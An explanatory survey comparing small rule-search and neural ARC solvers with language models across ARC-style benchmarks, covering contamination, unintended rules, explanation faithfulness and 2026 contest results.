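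ConceptARC's tasks appeared three years after Icecuber was released, so Icecuber's developer couldn't have read them before writing the program. The tasks were also new to GPT-4. Icecuber solved 77% of the test inputs about extending something to a boundary, while GPT-4 solved 7%. Both solved 23% of those about copying. Icecuber's large lead on the first concept shows that hand-written operations can carry over to new puzzles, but the tie on copying suggests that they do so only when they fit the puzzle. However, ConceptARC is based on the same core knowledge as ARC, so the general ideas behind its tasks were not new.

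*PotARCin* tested five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on P-ARC, a newer set of 50 handwritten tasks. To pass a task, a model had to use its rule correctly in five ways, such as writing it as a program and repairing a faulty example. By this standard, the models passed 21–58% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks but 1–8% of the P-ARC tasks.

Familiarity with the public tasks could explain much of this drop, but so could difficulty. The developers estimate that P-ARC is harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2. They showed each task to only two or three colleagues and kept it if at least one solved it, so P-ARC has no proper human score for comparison. Testing the same group of people on both sets would show how much of the drop to expect from difficulty alone. P-ARC is now public, so future models may train on it too.

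### Tests with old tasks in a new form

Researchers can also change a task's appearance while keeping its rule. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* recommends checking whether an improvement survives changes in irrelevant features, complexity and grid size. Changing the colours is the simplest option, since no ARC rule depends on a colour's name.

Showing a language model pictures instead of digits is a more drastic change, but a poor test of what it has seen before. OpenAI's o3 did far worse on ConceptARC with pictures than with text, but Beger and colleagues found that the models had trouble even recognising the size of a grid in an image. The drop could come from misreading the pictures rather than from having relied on familiar text.

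Shuffling the digits would be a cleaner test. If every 3 is swapped with a 7, for example, the text is just as easy to read, but any memorised grid no longer matches. A shuffle could also expose rules that depend on the digits' numerical order, such as the rule Gemini 2.5 Pro produced for sorting shapes by colour number.

Recolouring would reveal much less about specialised solvers. Joffe and Eliasmith's program treats colours as unrelated labels, and networks such as HRM train on recoloured copies of every task. Both should pass easily, because their designers built in the fact that colours are interchangeable. Only new task types can test for a designer's knowledge of the rules themselves.

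## Whether a correct grid shows that the rule was found

Even on a task that nobody has prepared for, a solver can reach the correct answer with the wrong rule. Here is an invented task in the style of 1D-ARC:

```
Pair A      022033330  ->  000033330
Pair B      066660100  ->  066660000
Pair C      010550888  ->  000000888

Test input  011044440  ->  ?
```

Most people would say that the longest block stays and the others disappear, which gives 000044440. A solver could get the same row by keeping the block with the highest digit. That rule fits all three pairs, although it would make no sense to someone looking at colours. Keeping the rightmost block also gives the right answer, even though it fails on pair B. Exact-match scoring can't tell these rules apart, but a second test input, 070222044, would:

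| Rule | Fits all the pairs? | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the longest block | yes | 000044440 | 000222000 |
| Keep the highest digit | yes | 000044440 | 070000000 |
| Keep the rightmost block | no | 000044440 | 000000044 |

### Asking for the rule

Researchers can ask a language model for the rule along with the grid. Beger and colleagues did this for the 480 test inputs of ConceptARC, using OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model worked from rows of digits and from images, with and without Python, and had one attempt at each puzzle. The team ran o3 at low and medium reasoning effort and gave the other two models 16,000 tokens for reasoning, roughly equivalent to medium effort.

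The human results came from the original ConceptARC study, in which paid online participants saw the puzzles as images. They got 73% of the grids right. The study collected their written rules only for correct grids.

Beger and colleagues sorted the rules into three classes, using the puzzle designers' own rules as a reference. A "correct-intended" rule uses the idea the designers had in mind, like keeping the longest block. A "correct-unintended" rule fits every demonstration pair in some other way, like keeping the highest digit. An "incorrect" rule fails on at least one pair, like keeping the rightmost block. One person classified each rule, another reviewed the classification, and the team discussed any disagreement. Four people also independently classified the same 192 rules, and two of them agreed on 85% of the rules on average. The classification is therefore fairly reliable, but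 another team's percentages for each class might differ by several points.

The table shows how often each model produced a correct grid and how the rules behind those correct grids were classified. The models ran at medium effort with Python.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
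| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

With text input, o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the team couldn't classify nearly a fifth of the human rules. Leaving those rules out raises the figure to 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the real gap could well be smaller than 20 points.

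Many of the unintended rules relied on the digits that stand for colours. In a task about above and below, o3 identified the misplaced colour as the one with the higher number, which happened to work in both demonstration pairs. Other rules used a stand-in for the real concept. To find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its own bounding box. This works when the other shapes cover much of the bottom one, but would fail if a shape higher up were full of gaps.

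Beger and colleagues don't call unintended rules mistakes. Digits have an order, and people might also use it if they received the puzzles as digits, though nobody has tested this. The team found signs that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, depends on the usual digits. Its average score on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks fell from 79% to 65% when they replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to process, so shortcuts might not explain the whole drop.

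### Too much credit with text, too little with images

The published shares can also be combined to show how often each model stated the intended rule across all 480 test inputs, whether or not its grid was correct:

| | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 46% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 57% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 24% |
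| Claude, images | 6.9% | 14% |

With text inputs, the grid scores of o3 and Gemini overstate how often they found the intended rule. This isn't true of Claude, which stated the intended rule about as often as o3 despite getting far fewer grids right. Some of Claude's errors were only in formatting, and accepting other formats would have raised its grid score from 55.0% to 59.2%.

When the puzzles are shown as images, the grid scores understate how well all three models find rules. Gemini stated the intended rule about four times as often as it produced the correct grid. Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as misplaced objects or colours matched to the wrong numbers, in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. A small solver that receives exact digits could easily outscore such a model without being any better at finding rules.

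More reasoning did not bring o3 much closer to the intended rules. With text and without Python, going from low to medium effort raised its share of correct grids from 68% to 77%. Its share of intended rules rose only from 54% to 55%, while its share of unintended rules rose from 21% to 28%. o3 seems to have used most of the extra effort to find other rules that fitted the pairs. These figures come from one run at each setting, so small differences may be due to chance. When the team ran each model three times on 48 of the test inputs, the overall shares were stable, but only about 55% of the inputs got the same class of rule every time.

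### How far to trust an explanation

Xu and colleagues ran a simpler version of this check in 2023 on their fifty easy ARC tasks. When GPT-4 received the grids as plain text, only 3 of its 13 correct answers had correct reasoning. Some of the other ten had no reasoning, even though the prompt included worked examples. When GPT-4 received ARGA's object lists, 20 of its 23 correct answers had correct reasoning, though the lists also left it less to explain. A missing explanation is also weaker evidence of a wrong rule than a false explanation is.

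A language model's explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the grid. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each stated rule matched the grid that came with it, and found that it did in 92–98% of cases with text and 94–97% with images. A match is most informative when the grid is wrong, because an unrelated explanation would rarely predict the same unusual mistake. When the grid is right, several rules may lead to it, as in the invented task. A model could also work out the grid in its hidden reasoning and then write a rule to fit it.

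Making a model use its rule in other ways is a stronger test. Besides the programming and repair tests mentioned earlier, *PotARCin* asks a model to tell valid pairs from invalid ones, make up a new pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, the share of tasks where a model passed all five tests was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than the share where it got the grid right. MiniMax M2.5 ranked above Kimi K2.5 on correct grids (73% to 63%) but below it on passing all five tests (21% to 39%).

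Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time if the results were independent. Models are also inconsistent from one run to the next. GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. On 20 tasks that it had initially passed, it failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials with a single test repeated five times. Using different tests therefore exposes more failures, but many of them are due to ordinary inconsistency.

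*PotARCin* also reports that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected here, since a correct program should nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. Each test also took place in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again. The result does show that a model can write a correct program once and still fail to apply the same rule the next time.

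### Rules that fit the pairs and fail the test

Rule-search programs avoid unreliable explanations because they run the same rule they output. Joffe and Eliasmith could therefore run their solver's rules on the demonstration pairs as well as the test inputs. The table gives the share of tasks in which every grid was correct.

| Test set | Demonstration pairs | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | 48.8% | 10.8% |
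| ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks | 33.5% | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation tasks | 11.7% | 0% |
| ConceptARC | 73.3% | 11.4% |
| Mini-ARC | 55.0% | 13.4% |
| KidsARC | 92.3% | 57.7% |
| 1D-ARC | 92.9% | 83.1% |
| Sort-of-ARC | 99.4% | 94.5% |

The solver reproduced all the demonstration pairs in 195 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks but solved only 43, so in at least 152 tasks it had a rule that fitted every pair but failed the test. The gap between reproducing the pairs and solving the task is small on 1D-ARC and Sort-of-ARC, and much larger on sets with more varied rules. In ConceptARC's ten tasks about extending something to a boundary, the solver reproduced all the pairs in nine but didn't fully solve any.

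One likely cause is the GENERATE operation, which can account for almost any output. The small networks that choose its settings can then memorise the few examples, which makes it easy to fit the pairs without learning anything that applies to a new grid.

Joffe and Eliasmith write that solving the demonstration pairs shows "some understanding" of a task, and that solving the test inputs shows "a true, generalizable understanding". The 152 failures are good reason to doubt the first claim. The second is also too strong, because the solver can get a test input right by learning "short" and "tall" when the real rule is about the shortest and tallest stripes. Beger and colleagues would call this a correct-unintended rule. People can read the solver's rules, so someone could sort them into the same three classes and compare the results directly with o3's.

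*Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) divides the failures of such programs into three kinds: the language can't express the rule, the search stops before finding it, or the program finds a rule that fits the demonstration pairs but gives the wrong test output. A language as flexible as Python can always express the rule, but it also allows useless programs that fit every pair, such as one that returns the stored outputs.

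The number of wrong programs that fit by accident is roughly

N × q<sup>k</sup>

where N is the number of wrong programs the search considers, q is the chance that one of them reproduces a given pair, and k is the number of pairs. With a million programs and a 1% chance per pair, about 100 wrong programs would fit two pairs, but only about one would fit three. This assumes that the pairs are independent, so pairs that closely resemble each other rule out fewer programs.

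Ferré also reports that false rules are more likely with fewer examples and with longer programs. His solver, MADIL, found rules that failed the test in 21 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and solved about 128, a much better ratio than Joffe and Eliasmith's. Both solvers prefer simple explanations, so that preference alone can't account for the difference. Chollet warned in 2019 that just choosing the simplest program that fits the pairs would probably not generalise well.

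### Networks that never state a rule

Small neural networks such as HRM and VARC output a grid without stating a rule, so researchers have to look for signs of one inside the network. In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) studied VARC, which has a label of 512 adjustable numbers for each task. They found that the labels often stayed close to their random starting values during VARC's usual test-time training, which adjusts the label and the rest of the network together. Keeping the labels fixed hardly lowered the score. VARC must therefore have stored most of what it learned about a test task in its 18 million weights, where it is much harder to read.

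They then froze the rest of the network and trained only the label. To see whether the labels now contained the rule, they made tasks from 15 known rules, such as moving a cell to the left and enlarging it. They used a linear probe, a simple formula for identifying the rule from the label. It was right 100% of the time with the new method and 11% with the usual one, compared with 7% for guessing. For ConceptARC's 16 concepts, the results were 61% and 21%, compared with 6% for guessing. The usual labels did hold some information about the rules, since a probe fitted to them identified 39% of the 15 rules.

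A probe can find only the rules that researchers look for, and a network may contain information that it doesn't use. Training the label alone solved 17% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks, which is some evidence that the label does guide the output. Training the rest of the network afterwards raised the score, but it also put part of the solution back into the weights. For the usual version of VARC, trying more inputs that follow the same rule is still the most practical test.

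### Human and machine mistakes

Wrong answers can also show what rule a solver was using. Moskvichev and colleagues found that many human errors on ConceptARC were careless slips, such as a grid one row too large, or near misses by people who had clearly understood the concept. Others were blank grids or copies of the input from people who had given up. Errors by GPT-4 and the winning programs from the 2020 competition were harder to interpret. In the H-ARC study, LeGris and colleagues found that wrong grids from people and from GPT-4o were about equally far from the correct grid, but the human and machine errors differed from each other in about a quarter of their cells on average.

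LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to reconstruct the rules behind such errors. They started with a correct program for each task, had a language model suggest changes to it, and kept a changed program only if it reproduced the wrong answer, with up to two mismatched cells allowed in larger grids. They excluded blank grids, copies and answers with only one or two wrong cells. The method reproduced 49% of 7,402 human errors and 52–63% of errors by two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

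In one task, the shape that differs from the rest turns red and the others turn blue. A program that turned the rightmost shape red reproduced the most common human error. That rule fits the first two demonstration pairs but fails on the third, so the people who made this error may have settled on a rule too early. Of the reconstructed human errors, 21% matched a rule that fitted some of the pairs and 2% matched one that fitted them all.

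Joffe and Eliasmith's solver fails differently from people, who seem to go wrong mainly by accepting a rule that the pairs contradict. In over 40% of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks the solver got wrong, its rule fitted every pair. The comparison is rough, because the human figure covers only the errors that the method could reproduce. Several programs can also produce the same wrong grid, so a reconstructed rule isn't necessarily the one a person used.

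Language models' errors had more in common with people's. Both most often went wrong by basing a choice on the wrong feature, such as an object's position when its shape mattered. Both also tended towards rules simpler than the correct one, and GPT-OSS-120B did so more strongly at lower reasoning effort. But different tasks were difficult for people and models. The correlation between their success rates across tasks was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models and effort settings.

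## Whether the lead holds on harder tasks and against newer models

Joffe and Eliasmith tested one program on sets of puzzles ranging from very easy to very hard, and other researchers tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, on several of the same sets. Comparing the results shows where the program's lead over GPT-4 ends.

### One solver from Sort-of-ARC to ARC-AGI-2

The table gives GPT-4's scores with plain prompting. The ConceptARC row is scored by test input across the 160 main tasks, and the other rows are scored by whole task.

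| Test set | Joffe and Eliasmith's solver | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort-of-ARC | 94.5% | – |
| 1D-ARC | 83.1% | 41.6% |
| ConceptARC | 17.3% | 19.2% |
| Mini-ARC | 13.4% | 23% |
| ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | 10.8% | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks | 3.0% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation tasks | 0% | – |

GPT-4 trailed the solver by more than 40 points on 1D-ARC but led it by about ten on Mini-ARC and on the ARC training tasks. Joffe and Eliasmith include GPT-4 in their results tables for 1D-ARC and ConceptARC, but not in those for Mini-ARC or ARC itself. GPT-4's training data may have included some of the ARC training tasks from the web. That is less likely for Mini-ARC, which appeared in 2022, after OpenAI had collected most of that data, and GPT-4's lead there is just as large. The solver's lead therefore disappears on sets with varied rules, even against GPT-4, an old model.

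The main reason is that the same operation solves many 1D-ARC tasks. MOVE alone seems to account for 199 of the 748 tasks the solver got right. In ARC, an operation that fits one task may help with only a handful of others.

Harder tasks also combine rules. Suppose a solver's language covers a third of the ideas that tasks require. It then has a one in three chance of covering a task that needs one idea, one in nine for two unrelated ideas, and one in 27 for three. ARC-AGI-2 consists largely of such combinations, and Joffe and Eliasmith's solver is especially weak at them. It cannot chain operations, and it can use each operation only once per object, so it would struggle with a task that copies a block both left and right.

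A solver with a true success rate of 2.5% would still score 0 out of 120 about one time in twenty, so this score doesn't prove that the solver can never solve an ARC-AGI-2 task. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a solver without neural networks. It uses an evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge, to find programs that compress the grids well. AlexNot solved 16 of the same 120 tasks (13.33%). Its developers could have read these tasks, so a score on hidden ones would be stronger evidence, but the result shows that rule search can score well above zero with a better algorithm and language.

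### Newer language models on the simplified sets

Yang and colleagues collected scores for newer language models on several simplified sets. Each model had one attempt. The table adds the solver's scores for comparison.

| System | Mini-ARC | ConceptARC | 1D-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joffe and Eliasmith's solver | 13.4% | 17.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4 | 24.1% | 24.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion weights | 22.0% | 26.0% | 55.0% |
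| DeepSeek R1 | 28.9% | – | – |
| o1-mini | 30.2% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 60.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 66.0% | – |
| o4-mini | – | 70.8% | – |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 after training on ARC-style tasks | 97.3% | 97.3% | 46.0% |

On ConceptARC, the solver was comparable to GPT-4, but three models from the first half of 2025 scored 60–71%, roughly four times the solver's score. The comparison with GPT-4 was already out of date when Joffe and Eliasmith's paper appeared that November.

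The 1D-ARC column has no score for any leading model of 2025 or 2026. Yang and colleagues copied the GPT-4 and Qwen-2.5 scores from a 2025 paper by Wang and Huang. GPT-4's 52% is ten points higher than Xu and colleagues had measured. Qwen-2.5's 55% may reflect special training, because Wang and Huang were working on synthetic ARC data. None of the models that Yang and colleagues tested before ARC training scored above 4%.

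The solver's 83.1% therefore remains higher than any language model's score in the table, but mainly because nobody has tested the models whose scores are missing. A current model that can solve most ARC-AGI-2 tasks would very probably do well on single rows. Testing one on all 900 tasks would cost about $400, even at the 45 cents per task that ARC Prize paid to run one open model on the much larger grids of ARC-AGI-2.

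Qwen3, in the last row, scored 97% on both ConceptARC and Mini-ARC but did badly on 1D-ARC. It started from NVARC, the winning entry of the 2025 competition. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that NVARC's training material included ConceptARC and Mini-ARC, so the two 97% scores partly measure practice on those sets. On 1D-ARC, which the paper does not list among the training sets, Qwen3 fell to about the level of GPT-4 with a plain prompt. The two other small models that Yang and colleagues trained did slightly better there, with 52% and 59%.

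The unusual shape of 1D-ARC grids may also have hurt these models. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, from October 2026, tested three models on 123 of the ARC-TGI generators. Accuracy fell sharply when a model trained on small grids was tested on large ones, or the reverse, although the rules were the same. A single row is an even bigger change for a model used to rectangles. The results suggest that a language model trained on ARC can be as narrow as a hand-written solver. However, the study covers only small models, the largest with about 14 billion weights, so it doesn't show that leading models have the same weakness. Writing a program also let a model solve some tasks that it never solved by drawing the grid.

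### HRM and TRM beside the language models of their time

Small programs led on ARC for several years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of solvers, dates the end of that lead to early 2024, when researchers began using language models to guide the search for programs. Until then, rule-search programs had the best scores and neural networks rarely exceeded 5%.

The best language models were already well ahead on ARC-AGI-1 when the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) appeared in June 2025. Wang and colleagues compared HRM with o3-mini and Claude 3.7, but six months earlier o3 had scored more than twice HRM's later result on the semi-private tasks, though at a much higher cost. HRM's six-point lead over o3-mini came from comparing HRM's score on the public tasks with o3-mini's score on the semi-private tasks, and it disappears when both are scored on the semi-private tasks.

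The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from October 2025, is easier to match with a language model on the public tasks. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) reports that o3-mini solved 33% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks with one attempt each. In Roye-Azar and colleagues' tests, TRM scored 29.25% with one attempt and 40% with two answers chosen by vote, so it leads o3-mini only with voting.

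The same paper presents SOAR, a method in which a language model writes programs, improves them and then trains on its own attempts. Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 billion parameters, solved 1% of the tasks in one attempt, 14.25% with 6,000 attempts, and 36.25% with 6,000 attempts after SOAR training. The last score beats o3-mini's 33%, but o3-mini wrote only one program per task. The researchers marked the comparison as fair and listed the number of attempts beside each score.

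TRM, a network with 7 million weights, solved 7.8% of the public tasks on ARC-AGI-2. Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026* gives ARC Prize's result for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model released a month after TRM, as 37.6% with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, at $2.20 per task. Yang and colleagues list Opus 4.5 at 7.8%, the same as TRM, but ARC Prize scores a model separately at each level of reasoning, and that figure almost certainly comes from a low one.

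Yang and colleagues write that their trained Qwen3, with 3.6 billion weights, outperforms strong closed-source models, but this depends on the settings used for those models. Qwen3 scored 33.06% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 7.8% for Opus 4.5 without thinking and 29.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. With thinking, Opus 4.5 would be ahead. The GPT-5.4 figure is probably also from a low setting, since the consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that the earlier GPT-5.2 had already passed 50%. IntuitionLabs also gives 69–75% for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. The test sets differ too, because Yang and colleagues tested their own model on the public tasks and took the other two scores from ARC Prize's leaderboard.

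Small systems had a stronger case on cost. At the end of 2025, NVARC cost 20 cents per task, about a tenth as much as Opus 4.5. But the cost of general models soon fell. Nguyen and Trinh report that ARC Prize later measured 42.4% for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, at 45 cents per task.

### The results of ARC Prize 2026

The 2026 contest, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, offers a better comparison because every entry faced the same conditions. Each program had twelve hours to solve 240 hidden tasks on a computer with four L4 graphics cards and no internet access. ARC Prize set a target of 85% on the private tasks.

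Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% in the results of 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%; the previous year's winner scored 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also describes the result as an offline score on hidden tasks. When the benchmark was made, members of the public solved about two thirds of the test pairs they attempted.

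A model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. During the contest, that leaderboard shows scores on 120 semi-private tasks, not the public ones, and the private tasks decide the final ranking. Other systems have published scores on the same 120 tasks, run on the same hardware. One is by Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, and several are by Nguyen and Trinh.

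| System | Weights before compression | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Frieder's coding agents | 176 billion | 87.2% |
| Nguyen and Trinh, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 56.7% |
| Nguyen and Trinh, Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 44.0% |
| Small model trained from scratch | 76 million | 35.7% |
| Nguyen and Trinh, NVARC with more training | 4 billion | 33.1% (mean of five runs) |
| Case and Danger, AlexNot with NVARC | 4 billion, plus rules | 31.5% |
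| NVARC as released | 4 billion | 29.0% (mean) |

Under equal conditions, the small model did at least as well as NVARC, which began as a language model and has more than 50 times as many weights. This is a success for a small system, but its lead over the improved NVARC is only 2.6 points. Nguyen and Trinh found that scores from identical NVARC runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.94 points, and with 120 tasks, each score has a margin of error of more than eight points.

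The small model roughly matches Opus 4.5's score from a year earlier with long thinking. Small networks have improved a great deal since TRM and mvakde's transformer scored only 7–8% on ARC-AGI-2, but they still trail the best entries by more than 50 points on the same computer. The description "trained from scratch" also doesn't specify how many synthetic ARC tasks the developers used.

Other recent claims are harder to check. *ARCANA*, a solver that shares its name with the set of analogy puzzles mentioned earlier, has 48 million weights. Its developers report 32.5% on ARC-AGI-2, 6.5 points more than a system based on xAI's language model Grok-4, and write that all their experiments followed the contest limits. But Grok-4 has 1.7 trillion weights by Yang and colleagues' count, far too many for the contest's four L4 cards, so the system's score can't have come from the real model under those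 limits. The developers also describe NVARC as based on LongT5, while Nguyen and Trinh describe it as based on Qwen3. A reader would need to know what the developers actually ran as baselines before accepting the lead.

### Language models that write small programs

Frieder's system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model. Several copies work as independent agents, each writing and testing programs for a task in its own workspace. Another agent then inspects the solutions and revises the proposed grids.

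Frieder had to compress the model to fit it on the contest computer. At the usual 16 bits per weight, its 176 billion weights need about 350 gigabytes of memory, but the computer's four L4 cards have 96 in total. The model contains many sub-networks called experts and uses only some of them for each word. Frieder removed some of the experts, stored the rest at three bits per weight, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. At three bits, even all 176 billion weights would need only about 66 gigabytes. One of the selected entries also used weights improved by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

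Nguyen and Trinh scored 30 points lower with the same model, though they give its size as 125 billion weights. The choice of language model therefore explains only part of a top score. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any one component.

Their work on Qwen3.8-27B is an example of such choices. In twelve hours, the computer could generate about 62,000 tokens per test input, enough for one long attempt at each but not two. They had the model start a long attempt at every input before any second attempts, and limited its thinking. After each answer, the model wrote a Python program, which the system tested on the demonstration pairs. If the program passed, its output could serve as the second answer. The score rose from 26.8% to 44.0%, mostly because of this procedure rather than extra training. The general model had at first scored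 slightly below the released NVARC, a specialised solver, on the same computer, and overtook it only with software designed for the contest.

Commercial models have benefited from similar methods. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from the company Poetiq that has GPT-5.2 write code for each task, runs and checks the code, repairs errors and combines several runs. An earlier version of this approach scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's own test in December 2025. Chollet and colleagues call this process a refinement loop, because feedback on each attempt guides the next. They also apply the term to small networks like TRM, which adjust their weights in response to errors instead of rewriting a program.

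"Small program against language model" therefore described the contest well in 2023 but describes it poorly now. In systems like Frieder's, a large model searches for a program, and a short program may produce the answer. The model replaces both the hand-written operations and the rules that decide what to try next. Because it writes in a general programming language, it isn't limited to a fixed list of operations such as MOVE and FILL.

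Faisal says all the winning solutions are open source but doesn't explain how Chen's works, so it may differ from Frieder's. Even so, a paper that claims a small solver beats language models should now compare it with a model that can write and test code, under the same time limit. The choice of what to compare the solver with matters at least as much on ARC-AGI-3, where the harness can change a model's score by 30 points or more.

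### Where small systems still have an advantage

Case and Danger report that AlexNot takes 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs $0.000035 per ARC-AGI-2 task. Qwen3.8-27B costs 45 cents per task, which would pay for nearly 13,000 tasks with AlexNot, but it solves about three times as large a share of them. The language model would be a waste of money for someone whose puzzles are all of the kinds AlexNot can handle.

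The saving is much smaller for someone who needs the other tasks solved too. Suppose AlexNot tries every task first, and the language model takes over whenever AlexNot fails. Even if it were always possible to tell when AlexNot was right, this would avoid only 13% of the language model's cost, reducing the average from 45 to about 39 cents. In practice, some wrong programs would also fit the demonstration pairs and be accepted as correct.

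A solver that uses little compute can still add correct answers to those of a larger one. AlexNot processes all 240 contest tasks in under five minutes, which leaves nearly the full twelve hours for NVARC. Case and Danger conclude from the two solvers' combined score of 31.53% that neural and symbolic methods work better together than alone. They may well be right, but the gain over NVARC's average is only 2.6 points, which could come from ordinary variation between runs.

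Small networks are also useful for studying how much a system can learn from very little data. mvakde built the 67-cent transformer for this purpose, and sets aside language models and solvers that rely on large amounts of synthetic data. A high score from Frieder's agents wouldn't show how much can be learned from little data, because their language model had already learned from a vast amount of text and code. More data doesn't always help, either. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 tasks from 12,000 new rules, but none of the NVARC versions they trained on synthetic tasks beat the one trained only on 1,920 real task records.

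Running offline is less of an advantage than it used to be, since the contest winners do it too. They still need four graphics cards, while AlexNot needs only an ordinary processor. AlexNot's solutions are also fully readable, unlike the weights of a network such as TRM. But people can also read a Python program written by a language model, so readability no longer distinguishes the small solvers from all larger systems.
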